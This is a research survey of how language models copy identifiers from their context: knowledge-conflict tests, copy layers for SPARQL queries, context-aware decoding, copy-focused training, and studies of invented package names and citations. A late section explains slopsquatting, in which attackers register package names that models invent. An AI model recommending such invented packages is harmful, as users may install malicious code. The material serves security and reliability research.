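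The study tested this on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using questions from PopQA. Each question came with a false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed. In the first situation, tested with 450 questions, the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. In the second, tested with 444, the conversation showed the model's earlier answer as its own reply, and the next message presented the false sentence as a new source contradicting that answer.

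For the third, 100 questions came with one of two instructions. One was to use only the document, and the other was to answer from the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
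| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

Telling the models to use their own knowledge made the largest difference for four of the five. The exception, DeepSeek V3, gave the false answer less often after committing to its own answer than after this instruction. Even then, about a quarter of its replies gave neither the false answer nor its earlier one.

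Once a model had committed to an answer, it was also more likely to switch to the false one if the subject was obscure. GPT-5.5 switched for 95% of questions about the most obscure third of subjects and 71% of those about the best-known third, measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude's figures were almost identical. When models saw the false sentence without having answered first, only Llama showed a clear effect of this kind. When a single message told GPT-5.5 what it had previously answered, it followed the false sentence 98% of the time. It did so less often only when the earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation.

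The results suggest that telling the model to use only the supplied document is an easy precaution for a system that looks up names. But this also makes a false document more dangerous, because the model will follow it as readily as a correct one. The opposite instruction gives some protection but loses the benefit of the lookup.

The tests were simpler than real use because the false answer came in one short, explicit sentence, which leaves little room for misreading. Some of these sentences were absurd, including one that made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC, the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 only 40%, so a switch to the false answer often replaced one error with another. The claim that coherence matters most in the first situation comes from comparing earlier studies,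 because Jeripity Venkata didn't vary coherence.

### Replacing real codes with random numbers

All these tests used ordinary names. Gashkov and colleagues tested identifiers by adding a third prompt to the Skype experiment. The second prompt lists the Wikidata codes that the query needs. The third replaces each code with a random number, so that Skype becomes kg:6211 and "developer" becomes kg:1548. A model can't have memorized these numbers, so it has to copy them. After the model writes its query, a program changes the numbers back to the real codes and runs the query.

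If models simply copied whatever codes they were given, this replacement would make no difference. On QALD-9-plus, a widely used set of questions about Wikidata, it lowered scores for nearly every model. The table gives the share of questions for which the query returned exactly the right answer, for some of the 11 open models in the experiment:

| Model | No codes supplied | Real codes | Random numbers |
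|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-r1 32B | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Supplying the codes helped a lot. Mistral-Large did far better than it did from memory, even when the supplied codes were random numbers it couldn't have memorized. Models can therefore copy codes from the context, but they do it better when the codes are familiar. The share of correct answers lost with random numbers ranged from about a tenth for Qwen 2.5 72B to two thirds for Qwen 2.5 7B.

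Memory could explain the loss in more than one way. A model may copy Q40984 more reliably because it has some memory of the code, or it may have memorized the whole query, since QALD-9-plus has been public for years. In some outputs, the models wrote real Wikidata codes that were not in the prompt instead of the random numbers. In a query about Jupiter's moons, one model used Wikidata's code for mass and also invented a readable identifier, kg:is_moon_of_Jupiter.

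But the third prompt differs from the second in other ways too. It doesn't mention Wikidata, so it gives a model less indication that the query should follow Wikidata's structure. It also gives entities and properties the same prefix, kg:, whereas the real codes distinguish them by wd: and wdt:. Some of the lost answers may therefore come from queries that used the right numbers in the wrong structure. A cleaner test would name Wikidata, keep both prefixes and change only the numbers.

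The results were much worse on MCWQ, a less widely used collection. The best score was 0.15 with real codes and 0.01 with random numbers. Gashkov and colleagues attribute this to a lack of memorization, and found that rewriting the questions in clearer English made little difference. But MCWQ questions also tend to combine more conditions, so they may be harder to turn into queries. All the models ran in a compressed form that stores each weight in about four bits, which may have lowered their scores. Gashkov and colleagues didn't test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

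### When the documents don't contain the answer

A lookup can also return documents that don't contain the requested name. The model should then report that the answer is missing. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models around the end of 2025 and measured how often they gave an answer anyway.

Roig filled a database with made-up entities and facts, and used templates to turn it into documents. Because the database records everything in the documents, a program could grade the answers without human or AI judges. Some questions asked for facts in the documents. Others asked about entities that appear nowhere in them, or about details missing from a particular document. The fabrication rate is the share of wrong answers to this second group of questions. Roig tested three context lengths, from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, although only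 11 models could handle the longest.

The table shows some of the results. The rates are the lowest that each model achieved at any temperature setting, so ordinary use would probably produce somewhat higher ones:

| Model | Facts found, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
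| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of these questions at the shortest context length, and fabrication usually increased with longer contexts. The temperature setting made much less difference than the choice of model. Temperature zero, which many people use to make answers more reliable, gave the lowest fabrication rate in slightly fewer than half of the set-ups.

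Finding facts and recognising their absence seem to be separate skills. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B each found about nine in ten of the facts that were present, but their fabrication rates differed by 46 percentage points. A test that covers only names in the documents would rate them about equally. Size doesn't explain such differences, since Llama 3.1 405B fabricated more often than the much smaller Qwen3 Next 80B. Roig suggests that training matters more than scale.

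No model could have remembered facts about these made-up entities, so fabrication here isn't a case of memory overriding the context. A model may have invented the answer or copied a detail about another entity in the documents. Roig's rate doesn't separate the two, but the distinction matters for codes because a registry check can't catch a real code copied from the wrong entry.

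## What changes when copying is missing, and when it is strengthened?

Current language models can copy from their context but don't always do so. To find out how much copying contributes, researchers have compared networks that copy well with similar ones that copy badly or not at all. Others have made models copy more than they normally would. Copying helps most with identifiers a model has never seen, but a model that copies more also repeats more false information from its context.

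### How a copy layer works

Older translation networks chose each word from a fixed list compiled from their training data. They couldn't write a code that wasn't on the list, even if it was in the input. Models such as GPT avoid this limit because they can spell out any code from smaller tokens.

At each step, a pointer network selects a position in its input and outputs whatever is there, so it can output a string that never appeared in its training data. But it can't output anything that isn't in the input, such as the SPARQL keyword SELECT.

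Two later designs, CopyNet in 2016 and the pointer-generator in 2017, do both. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built the pointer-generator to summarize news articles, because existing networks often got factual details wrong. At each step, it calculates a probability c of copying instead of generating, and combines the two options:

P(w) = (1 − c) × P_generate(w) + c × P_copy(w)

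P_generate(w) is the probability of the word w according to the part of the network that uses the fixed list. P_copy(w) is the share of the network's attention on the places where w appears in the input. The network learns when to copy, so c might be close to 0 when the next word is SELECT and close to 1 when it is a code. CopyNet is similar but learns a separate score for copying each input word.

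Suppose the question about Skype arrives with its codes already marked, as "Who is the wdt:P178 of wd:Q40984?" Skype's code never appeared in training, but Microsoft's did. The network has reached the point in the query where Skype's code belongs, and c is 0.9:

| Candidate | P_generate | P_copy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| wd:Q40984 (Skype) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.765 |
| wdt:P178 (developer) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
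| Microsoft's code | 0.60 | 0 | 0.060 |

The network writes Skype's code when it has the copy layer, but without it, the network chooses using the P_generate column alone and writes Microsoft's code, which is real but wrong. If the network treats each code as a single word, as in this example, it copies the whole code in one step, so it can't get a single digit wrong, though it can still copy the wrong code.

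Summarization models also copied from the wrong places. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, found that pointer-generators come to copy most of the time but still make factual errors because their attention moves between unrelated parts of the article. Boutkan (2019), in *Point-less*, suggests that the networks learn to copy early in training, which leaves the generating part undertrained.

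### Copying codes into SPARQL queries

In *A Copy Mechanism for Handling Knowledge Base Elements in SPARQL Neural Machine Translation*, Hirigoyen, Zouaq and Reyd (2022) added a copy layer to two networks that translate questions into SPARQL queries, and trained both from scratch. One was a Transformer, the type of network behind GPT and Llama, and the other was ConvS2S, which processes text with convolutions. The queries were for DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia. Most DBpedia identifiers are made of readable words or names, such as dbr:Ralf_Schumacher for the racing driver.

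The questions came from templates, so Hirigoyen and colleagues knew which words stood for which code and could replace the words with codes automatically. For example, "whose relatives is ralf schumacher" became "whose dbp:relatives is dbr:Ralf_Schumacher". They also gave the codes only to the copy layer, so the main network could learn the grammar of queries without learning any codes.

The table shows how often the queries returned the right answer on three collections of marked questions, averaged over three runs:

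| Collection | Transformer | Transformer with copying | ConvS2S | ConvS2S with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monument | 92.8% | 100% | 95.3% | 100% |
| LC-QuAD | 51.9% | 97.6% | 52.9% | 97.4% |
| DBNQA | 47.8% | 85.1% | 45.2% | 86.9% |

More than 90% of the codes in the Monument test also appear in its training data, so the networks did well there even without copying. On the other two collections, LC-QuAD and DBNQA, the copy layer nearly doubled accuracy. Hirigoyen and colleagues found that marking the codes without adding a copy layer had little effect. The Transformer's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 51.9% on LC-QuAD and from 46.4% to 47.8% on DBNQA.

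They then wrote 250 new questions for each collection, using only codes that were absent from the training data. About 70% of the correct queries for these questions return an empty or negative result, such as a count of zero, so a wrong query could easily match by accident. Hirigoyen and colleagues therefore didn't report accuracy. They used BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a query shares with the correct one, on a scale where 100 means the two are identical:

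| Unseen codes from | Transformer | Transformer with copying | ConvS2S | ConvS2S with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monument | 65.6 | 100 | 48.3 | 100 |
| LC-QuAD | 56.8 | 85.7 | 61.0 | 90.2 |
| DBNQA | 41.2 | 79.8 | 40.7 | 89.1 |

The networks without a copy layer couldn't write the new codes, yet their BLEU scores were between 41 and 66, because much of a query consists of keywords and variables. A BLEU score of 86 therefore doesn't mean that 86% of the queries were right. But the perfect score on Monument shows that a copy layer can place codes that weren't in the network's training data.

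Hirigoyen and colleagues report that without copying, the networks replaced a new code with the one they had seen most often in similar contexts, but give no count of these substitutions.

### Models that copy without a copy layer

These networks had no pretraining, unlike T5 and BART, two Transformers that learned from large collections of text before being trained to write queries. In *Modern Baselines for SPARQL Semantic Parsing*, Banerjee, Nair and colleagues (2022) gave T5, BART and a pointer-generator questions followed by the correct codes and their labels in random order. The pointer-generator had no such pretraining but used embeddings from a pretrained model.

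T5-small, which has 60 million parameters and no copy layer, did best of these models. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missing and wrong answers, was 0.90 on LC-QuAD 1.0 and 0.92 on LC-QuAD 2.0, a larger collection of questions about Wikidata. The pointer-generator scored 0.88 and 0.86 with a second model reranking its queries, and BART scored 0.84 and 0.64. Banerjee and colleagues credit T5's pretraining for its results. The pointer-generator also used an older type of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the copy layer.

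In the errors that Banerjee and colleagues examined, the pointer-generator never changed a code while copying it, but T5 and BART sometimes did. They wrote "Barack-Obama" for "Barack_Obama", for example, and "notabilityWork" for "notableWork". This happened in 60 of 100 sampled BART errors on DBpedia questions and 26 of 100 T5 errors. It didn't happen with Wikidata's numeric codes, so the models may have been copying readable codes partly by meaning instead of letter by letter.

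T5's accuracy was close to zero when identifiers appeared as full web addresses, because it split the addresses into fragments and failed to join them up again. Replacing the start of each address with a special token solved this.

To test the copy layer more directly, Diallo, Reyd and Zouaq (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Neural SPARQL Query Generation from Natural Language Questions*, added one to BART and T5-small. They put the codes either in place of the names in the question or in a list after the question. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

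| Collection and position of codes | BART | BART with copy layer | T5 | T5 with copy layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 1.0, in place | 87 | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| LC-QuAD 1.0, in a list | 84 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0, in place | 84 | 85 | 94 | 72 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0, in a list | 84 | 72 | 90 | 58 |
| DBNQA, in place | 79 | 90 | 97 | 54 |
| DBNQA, in a list | 82 | 91 | 94 | 16 |

The copy layer helped BART in five of the six tests and made T5 worse in all six. T5 could already copy well, and the layer had a drawback. Like Hirigoyen and colleagues, Diallo and colleagues hid the codes from the main network, so two questions with the same wording around the codes looked identical to it. For example, "what is the country for head of state of mahmoud abbas" and "what is the medication for significant drug interaction of erythromycin" both become "what is the ___ for ___ of ___". The unknown item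 should be the subject of the triple in the first query and the value in the second. The main network always chose the arrangement that was more common in training.

The position of the codes also strongly affected the accuracy of the networks without pretraining. With a copy layer, the Transformer answered 95% of the LC-QuAD 1.0 questions correctly when the codes replaced the names, but only 2% when the codes came in a list. With a list, a network has to match each label to its part of the question. ConvS2S's accuracy dropped less, from 96% to 77%.

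Templates also made the task easier. Diallo and colleagues trained models on LC-QuAD 1.0's template questions and tested them on human rewordings with codes in a list. T5 without a copy layer got 34% right, and ConvS2S with a copy layer got 23%. Training on reworded questions raised these figures to 72% and 52%. So the near-perfect results of Hirigoyen and colleagues depend on predictable wording and on codes already in the right places. The codes also came from the correct queries, as they did in the Skype experiment by Gashkov and colleagues, so the networks never had to choose between entities with the same name.

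### Does missing copying cause confident fabrication?

Diallo and colleagues also classified the errors in the queries and found that no model with a copy layer produced a nonexistent code in any test. The design nearly guarantees this, because the layer can only select codes that are in the question.

Without a copy layer, models sometimes invented codes. The rates given here are rough estimates from published error shares and accuracy figures. On LC-QuAD 1.0, with the codes in place of the names, BART wrote a nonexistent code for about 1% of the questions and a real but wrong code for about 6%. With the copy layer, these rates fell to 0% and about 1%. But on the equivalent LC-QuAD 2.0 questions, the layer raised T5's rate of real but wrong codes from about 2% to about 11%.

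Models made far more errors when the question contained no codes and they had to recall them. In that setting, T5 used a real but wrong code for roughly 79% of the LC-QuAD 2.0 questions and a nonexistent one for about 3%. According to Diallo and colleagues, nonexistent codes were more common with DBpedia, because a mistake in a readable code is less likely to produce another real code.

Diallo and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B. The better one got only 23% of the LC-QuAD 2.0 questions right with the codes listed in its instructions. They attribute the invented codes partly to the lack of a copy mechanism, which they say forces the models to rely on what they learned in pretraining. But T5-small got 90% right with a similar list and no copy layer, and the later models that Gashkov and colleagues tested could copy random numbers without one. Something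 else must therefore explain most of the poor results. One possible cause, which Diallo and colleagues also mention, is that the models saw little SPARQL in pretraining.

The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that a network writes more wrong codes when it can't copy, and that most of these are real codes for other things. Neither Hirigoyen and colleagues nor Diallo and colleagues measured confidence, so it is unknown whether the network is more confident in its wrong codes. The network also can't express doubt in a query, because it must fill each slot with a code even when it has no good candidate.

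### Models with a fixed-size memory

A Transformer doesn't need a copy layer because it keeps a state for every earlier token, and its attention heads can access any of them. State space models such as Mamba instead read the text once and update a memory of fixed size. This reduces the computation needed for long texts, but the models have to compress what they read.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that this limits copying. A memory of m bits can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If the vocabulary has D tokens, there are D^L possible strings of L tokens. When two strings leave the memory in the same state, the model gives the same output for both, so it can copy at most one of them correctly. For random strings this gives:

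error rate ≥ 1 − 2ᵐ / D^L

A list of 1,000 random seven-digit codes contains about 23,000 bits of information. A model whose memory is one bit too small could reproduce at most half of such lists exactly, and each further missing bit would halve that maximum.

A Transformer with just two layers can provably copy very long strings. It finds an earlier place where the last n tokens appeared and writes the token that came next. This works unless the same n tokens appear twice in the string. In a random string of L tokens, each drawn from D possible tokens, the probability of a repeat is less than L² / Dⁿ, so for 1,000 random digits, matching the last eight keeps the error rate under 1%.

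These proofs show what a network could do, but not what it learns. Many state space models have enough memory for ordinary lists. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a memory of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They therefore trained networks of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings. The Transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than the best of the fixed-memory models. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, the Transformers could copy somewhat longer ones, whereas Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 tokens.

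The trained Transformer seems to use roughly the method in the proof. Its accuracy hardly changed when the string contained a repeated sequence of up to four tokens, but fell when the repeated sequence had five or more.

Jelassi and colleagues also compared existing Pythia and Mamba models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. In one test, the models received a made-up phone book with entries such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777" and had to give the number for one of the names, which is much like looking up an opaque code in a list. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) did better than the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). Mamba was slightly better than Pythia at predicting text in general, so its poor copying wasn't due to being a weaker model overall.

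The results also depended on how easily the text could be compressed. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words in the passages to be copied, which made them harder to compress, accuracy fell for both types of model, but more for Mamba. Even the largest Mamba model failed on every shuffled passage of 300 tokens. Opaque codes are similarly hard to compress.

A fixed-size memory is less of a problem when the question comes first. In a test with small models, fixed-memory networks did as well as the best Transformer when they received the search key before the text. They could then use the key to find the part they needed and remember only that. Putting the question before a list of codes might therefore help such a model.

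These tests measured accuracy but did not distinguish wrong numbers that were invented from those that belonged to someone else in the phone book. They also covered only pure state space models. Jelassi and colleagues recommend hybrids that combine a fixed-size memory with some form of attention, which could avoid much of the problem.

### Giving the context more weight

Strengthening copying doesn't always require changes to a network. In context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, a program runs the model twice for every token, once with the context and once without. It then combines the two sets of logits:

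new logit = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. In terms of probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to:

p(with context) × [p(with context) / p(without context)]^α

A token therefore gains probability if the context makes it more likely and loses probability if the context makes it less likely. If the context makes no difference to any token, the probabilities stay the same.

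Take the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is", and treat the first sentence as the context. Suppose the model gives these probabilities to "Warsaw", "London" and one other token:

| Token | Without context | With context (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| London | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Other | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

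The context raises the probability of "London" from 0.01 to 0.40, but the model would still answer "Warsaw". The adjustment amplifies that rise and makes "London" the answer. The user wants this if the context is a trusted document with newer information. Here it produces a false answer, because the formula has no term for whether the context is true.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on four families of models: OPT, GPT, LLaMA and FLAN-T5. It made summaries more faithful to their sources, raising LLaMA's scores on measures of factual accuracy by 14.3%. It was especially effective when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training. These models all date from 2023 or earlier. In tests by Jeripity Venkata, more recent models followed a single clear passage nearly all the time, so they have less to gain from the method in simple cases.

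The formula also does little to help a model choose between two codes in the context. Suppose the context lists the codes for tremor and ataxia, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35 to their next tokens. Without the list, each would have a probability of 0.001. With α = 1, the probabilities become about 0.75 and 0.25, so the method widens the lead of the code that was already ahead, even if it is the wrong one.

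Researchers are still working on such side effects. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to keep the method from making outputs worse in neutral cases. Another approach, similar to the experiments on copying heads, is to strengthen the attention that supports copying. In *CoDA*, Shi, Xie and colleagues do this for RAG systems, where they found that factual and hallucinated tokens begin to differ in the middle and later layers.

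### Training a model to copy

Training can make a preference for copying permanent. Longpre and colleagues did this by training models on passages in which they had swapped the answer. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer answers made largely of text from the source.

They started from RAGTruth, the collection of responses with marked hallucinations, and measured how much six models copied when answering 839 questions. One measure, copy coverage, is the share of an answer's tokens that belong to copied fragments. The other, copy density, gives more weight to long fragments:

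coverage = (sum of fragment lengths) / answer length

density = (sum of squared fragment lengths) / answer length

If a ten-token answer contains eight separate copied words, coverage and density are both 0.8. If it contains one copied phrase of eight tokens, coverage is still 0.8 but density is 6.4. Models that copied more tended to hallucinate less, but with only six models, this is weak evidence that copying was the cause.

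Long and colleagues then created training examples from 365 questions with source texts. For each question, the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote three ordinary answers and three that copied heavily from the source. One copying method selected relevant sentences from the source and put them in order. Another added short transitions between the sentences. The third had a "writer" draft an answer and a "reviewer" ask for revisions until the answer contained enough copied text.

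Automatic filters removed answers that were unfaithful to the source, irrelevant or hard to read, and a language model compared the rest. Where a correct answer was available, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the best copying answer and added wrong conclusions to the other copying answers. This produced about five pairs per question, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They trained three small models on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

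The main test was FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions with passages that support false answers. A model scored a point for choosing the answer in the passage. The table compares the copy-trained models with the best of the other methods, first for choosing an option and then for including the expected wording in a written answer:

| Base model | Choice, copy-trained | Choice, best other | Written, copy-trained | Written, best other |
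|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.8% | 80.2% | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.3% | 77.1% | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 68.1% | 41.0% | 36.2% |

The copy-trained models' lead is large when models choose an option and much smaller when they write the answer. Written scores are low partly because the expected answers are long and have to match exactly. The comparison also favours the copy-trained models, since 241 of their 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues left those questions out of the test, but the models had still been trained on the same kind of question. For Llama 3.1, the comparison included no other trained models, which may explain the especially wide gap.

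ConFiQA, a collection of altered passages based on Wikidata facts, is a fairer test because the copy-trained models weren't trained on any of it. On Llama 3 8B, copy training beat the best other method not trained on ConFiQA by 5 to 9 percentage points, but trailed a method trained on 18,000 ConFiQA examples by 5 to 8 points. Coming this close with 365 training questions is impressive, even though each question produced several training pairs.

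The training also helped when the passages were true. On the two harder parts of ConFiQA, the three models' average score with unaltered passages rose from 84.5% to 94.4%. So the models didn't just learn to accept falsehoods. This result is also more relevant to a system that looks things up in a reliable source.

Copying was only part of the reason for the improvement, and the model also needed to learn which answer to commit to. When Long and colleagues removed the copied answers from the training data, Llama 3.1 8B did worse on ConFiQA. But when they kept the copying and left out the right and wrong conclusions, accuracy often fell almost to that of the original model.

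Copying more text doesn't necessarily help either. CoCoLex, another method in the comparison, encourages copying while the model writes. With Llama 3 8B, its typical answer had a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50, compared with 0.84 and 10 for the copy-trained model. But only 17.9% of CoCoLex's written answers on FaithEval contained the expected answer. Long and colleagues suggest that it copied whole stretches of the passage without selecting the relevant part.

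To see what the training had changed, Long and colleagues compared the probabilities of words found in the source with those of words the model preferred when it had no source. After training, words from the source had more influence and the others had less. The internal states associated with source words stayed almost the same, while those associated with remembered words changed considerably. They conclude that the training mainly reduced the model's confidence in its own memory. This is plausible, but it relies on classifying words by where they appear, and the model may also remember a word that is in the source.

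The gains were largest when the source stated the answer clearly. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed about the evidence, copy training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. On questions where the experts had at first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama 3.1's accuracy fell slightly. The method assumes that the source contains the answer, so it could make a model more likely to copy an irrelevant detail when the search fails to find the right document.

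The training also made Llama 3 8B more likely to repeat false information. Before the training, it chose the false answer in the passage 66.5% of the time, according to the published FaithEval results. Afterwards it did so 92.8% of the time. This counts as success because FaithEval measures faithfulness to the passage, but a user who wanted the scientific facts would be worse off. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method can lead a model to reproduce biased or incorrect sources word for word.

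## How often do current models invent packages and citations, and does web search stop them?

In tests from 2026, five models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they named. Without web search, most models invented a much larger share of their citations. Search helps, but three models with web search wrote a completely correct reference only about half the time, even though the prompt included the paper's title.

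### Software packages

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, using a short command that includes the package's name. Models that write code often include these commands, and sometimes the package they name doesn't exist.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked each of five models almost 40,000 programming questions in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. About half the questions came from the forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries. A name counted as nonexistent only if two different methods failed to find it on two occasions at least 12 hours apart. A name that someone registered after the model wrote it still counted as invented.

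Python code often loads a package under a different name from the one used to install it. The package opencv-python, for example, loads as cv2. Churilov therefore excluded names of this kind unless a model had tried to install them. These are the shares of invented packages:

| Model | All package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
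| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package mentioned and the lowest rate per answer, because it gave no usable code for 32% of the questions. Churilov ran it at minimal reasoning effort to save money, so it might do better at other settings.

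The questions came from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, almost the same as the best model in 2026. Commercial models have improved little on this test. Open models seem to have improved a lot, but the only one in the newer study is DeepSeek V3.2, and smaller open models may still do much worse.

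The comparison isn't exact. Churilov removed several kinds of false alarm, which lowers the 2026 rates. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would also make them look better than they are. The models couldn't consult a registry, so the rates don't apply to coding agents that look up a package before installing it.

All five models invented packages more often when answering questions written by a language model than when answering questions from Stack Overflow. Across the models, the rates were 4.8% and 5.4% on the two sets of generated questions, and 2.3% and 3.1% on the two Stack Overflow sets. Churilov suggests this is because the generated questions are less like the models' training text.

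### Names that all five models invent

The five models invented 2,282 different package names, including 104 that all five invented. These 104 are less than 5% of the names but account for about 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package.

Just over half of the shared names are one character away from the name of a real package. Another four begin with "@ember/", like the modules of Ember, a JavaScript framework. Those modules come inside Ember's main package, so a programmer can't install them separately. Churilov suggests that the models learned informal package names from the same tutorials, or extended the same naming conventions too far. Because package names are mostly made of words, different models can also build the same wrong name.

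An invented package name becomes a security risk when models repeat it. Anyone can register an unused name, so a criminal could publish harmful code under a name that models often invent. An installation command that used to fail would then install the harmful code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. A name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker because few people will try to install it. If five models invent the same name, the attack could reach the users of all five.

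Within about six months, someone had registered only 25 of these 2,282 names, or about 1%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of them. At least 23 names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed.

The list of shared names was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026, so Churilov could test whether publishing a name makes people more likely to register it. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. With groups this small, the test could reliably detect only a rise in the registration rate to about 10%.

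Once someone registers an invented package name, it points to a real but wrong package, and checking that the package exists no longer catches the error. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for suspicious packages and found that half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI. This is weak evidence about ordinary use, because they mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B and wrote about a third of their prompts to provoke inventions. Their detector most often flagged "pil", which is close to "PIL", the name Python code uses to import the image package Pillow.

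### Citations without search

Models invent citations more often than package names. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers. They asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the missing reference without searching the web. They counted a reference as fabricated if none of four large bibliographic indexes had a paper with that title.

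Across all the models, 55.4% of responses were fabricated, but this average includes old and very small models. The five models from 2026 did better, with fabricated references in 35.3% of their responses and no errors in the checked details in another 31.8%. The remaining third were mostly real papers with wrong details, or refusals.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% and rarely declined. Declining was often reasonable in this test, because 50 of the 69 missing references were fabrications that had got into print, so there may have been no obvious paper for the model to name.

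A reference can also point to a real paper and still be wrong. The table shows how often three models named a real paper with a working identifier, how often they got the authors of those papers right, and how often the whole reference was correct:

| Model | Real paper, working identifier | Authors right, among those | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
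| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

When a citation listed the wrong authors, the models had usually given the right first author and invented the others. This may be because much academic writing shortens a list of authors to the first one and "et al.", so the first author appears with the paper in training data more often than the rest. The models also made mistakes with PubMed numbers, which don't describe the paper. One model gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the number of a paper on orthodontics.

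### When models agree on a citation

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for important papers on about 100 topics, again without search. A program compared the resulting 69,557 citations with three databases and scored each out of 100, based mostly on how well the title matched. Citations that scored below 80 counted as hallucinations. The hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

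The rates depend heavily on the threshold. Of the citations counted as hallucinations, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model look up 75 citations in this range, 71 turned out to be real. Counting them as real lowers the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%, which is probably closer to the truth. Claude Haiku 4.5 still has the second-highest rate after this change, although it invented the fewest packages per mention in Churilov's study, so a low rate for one kind of identifier is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

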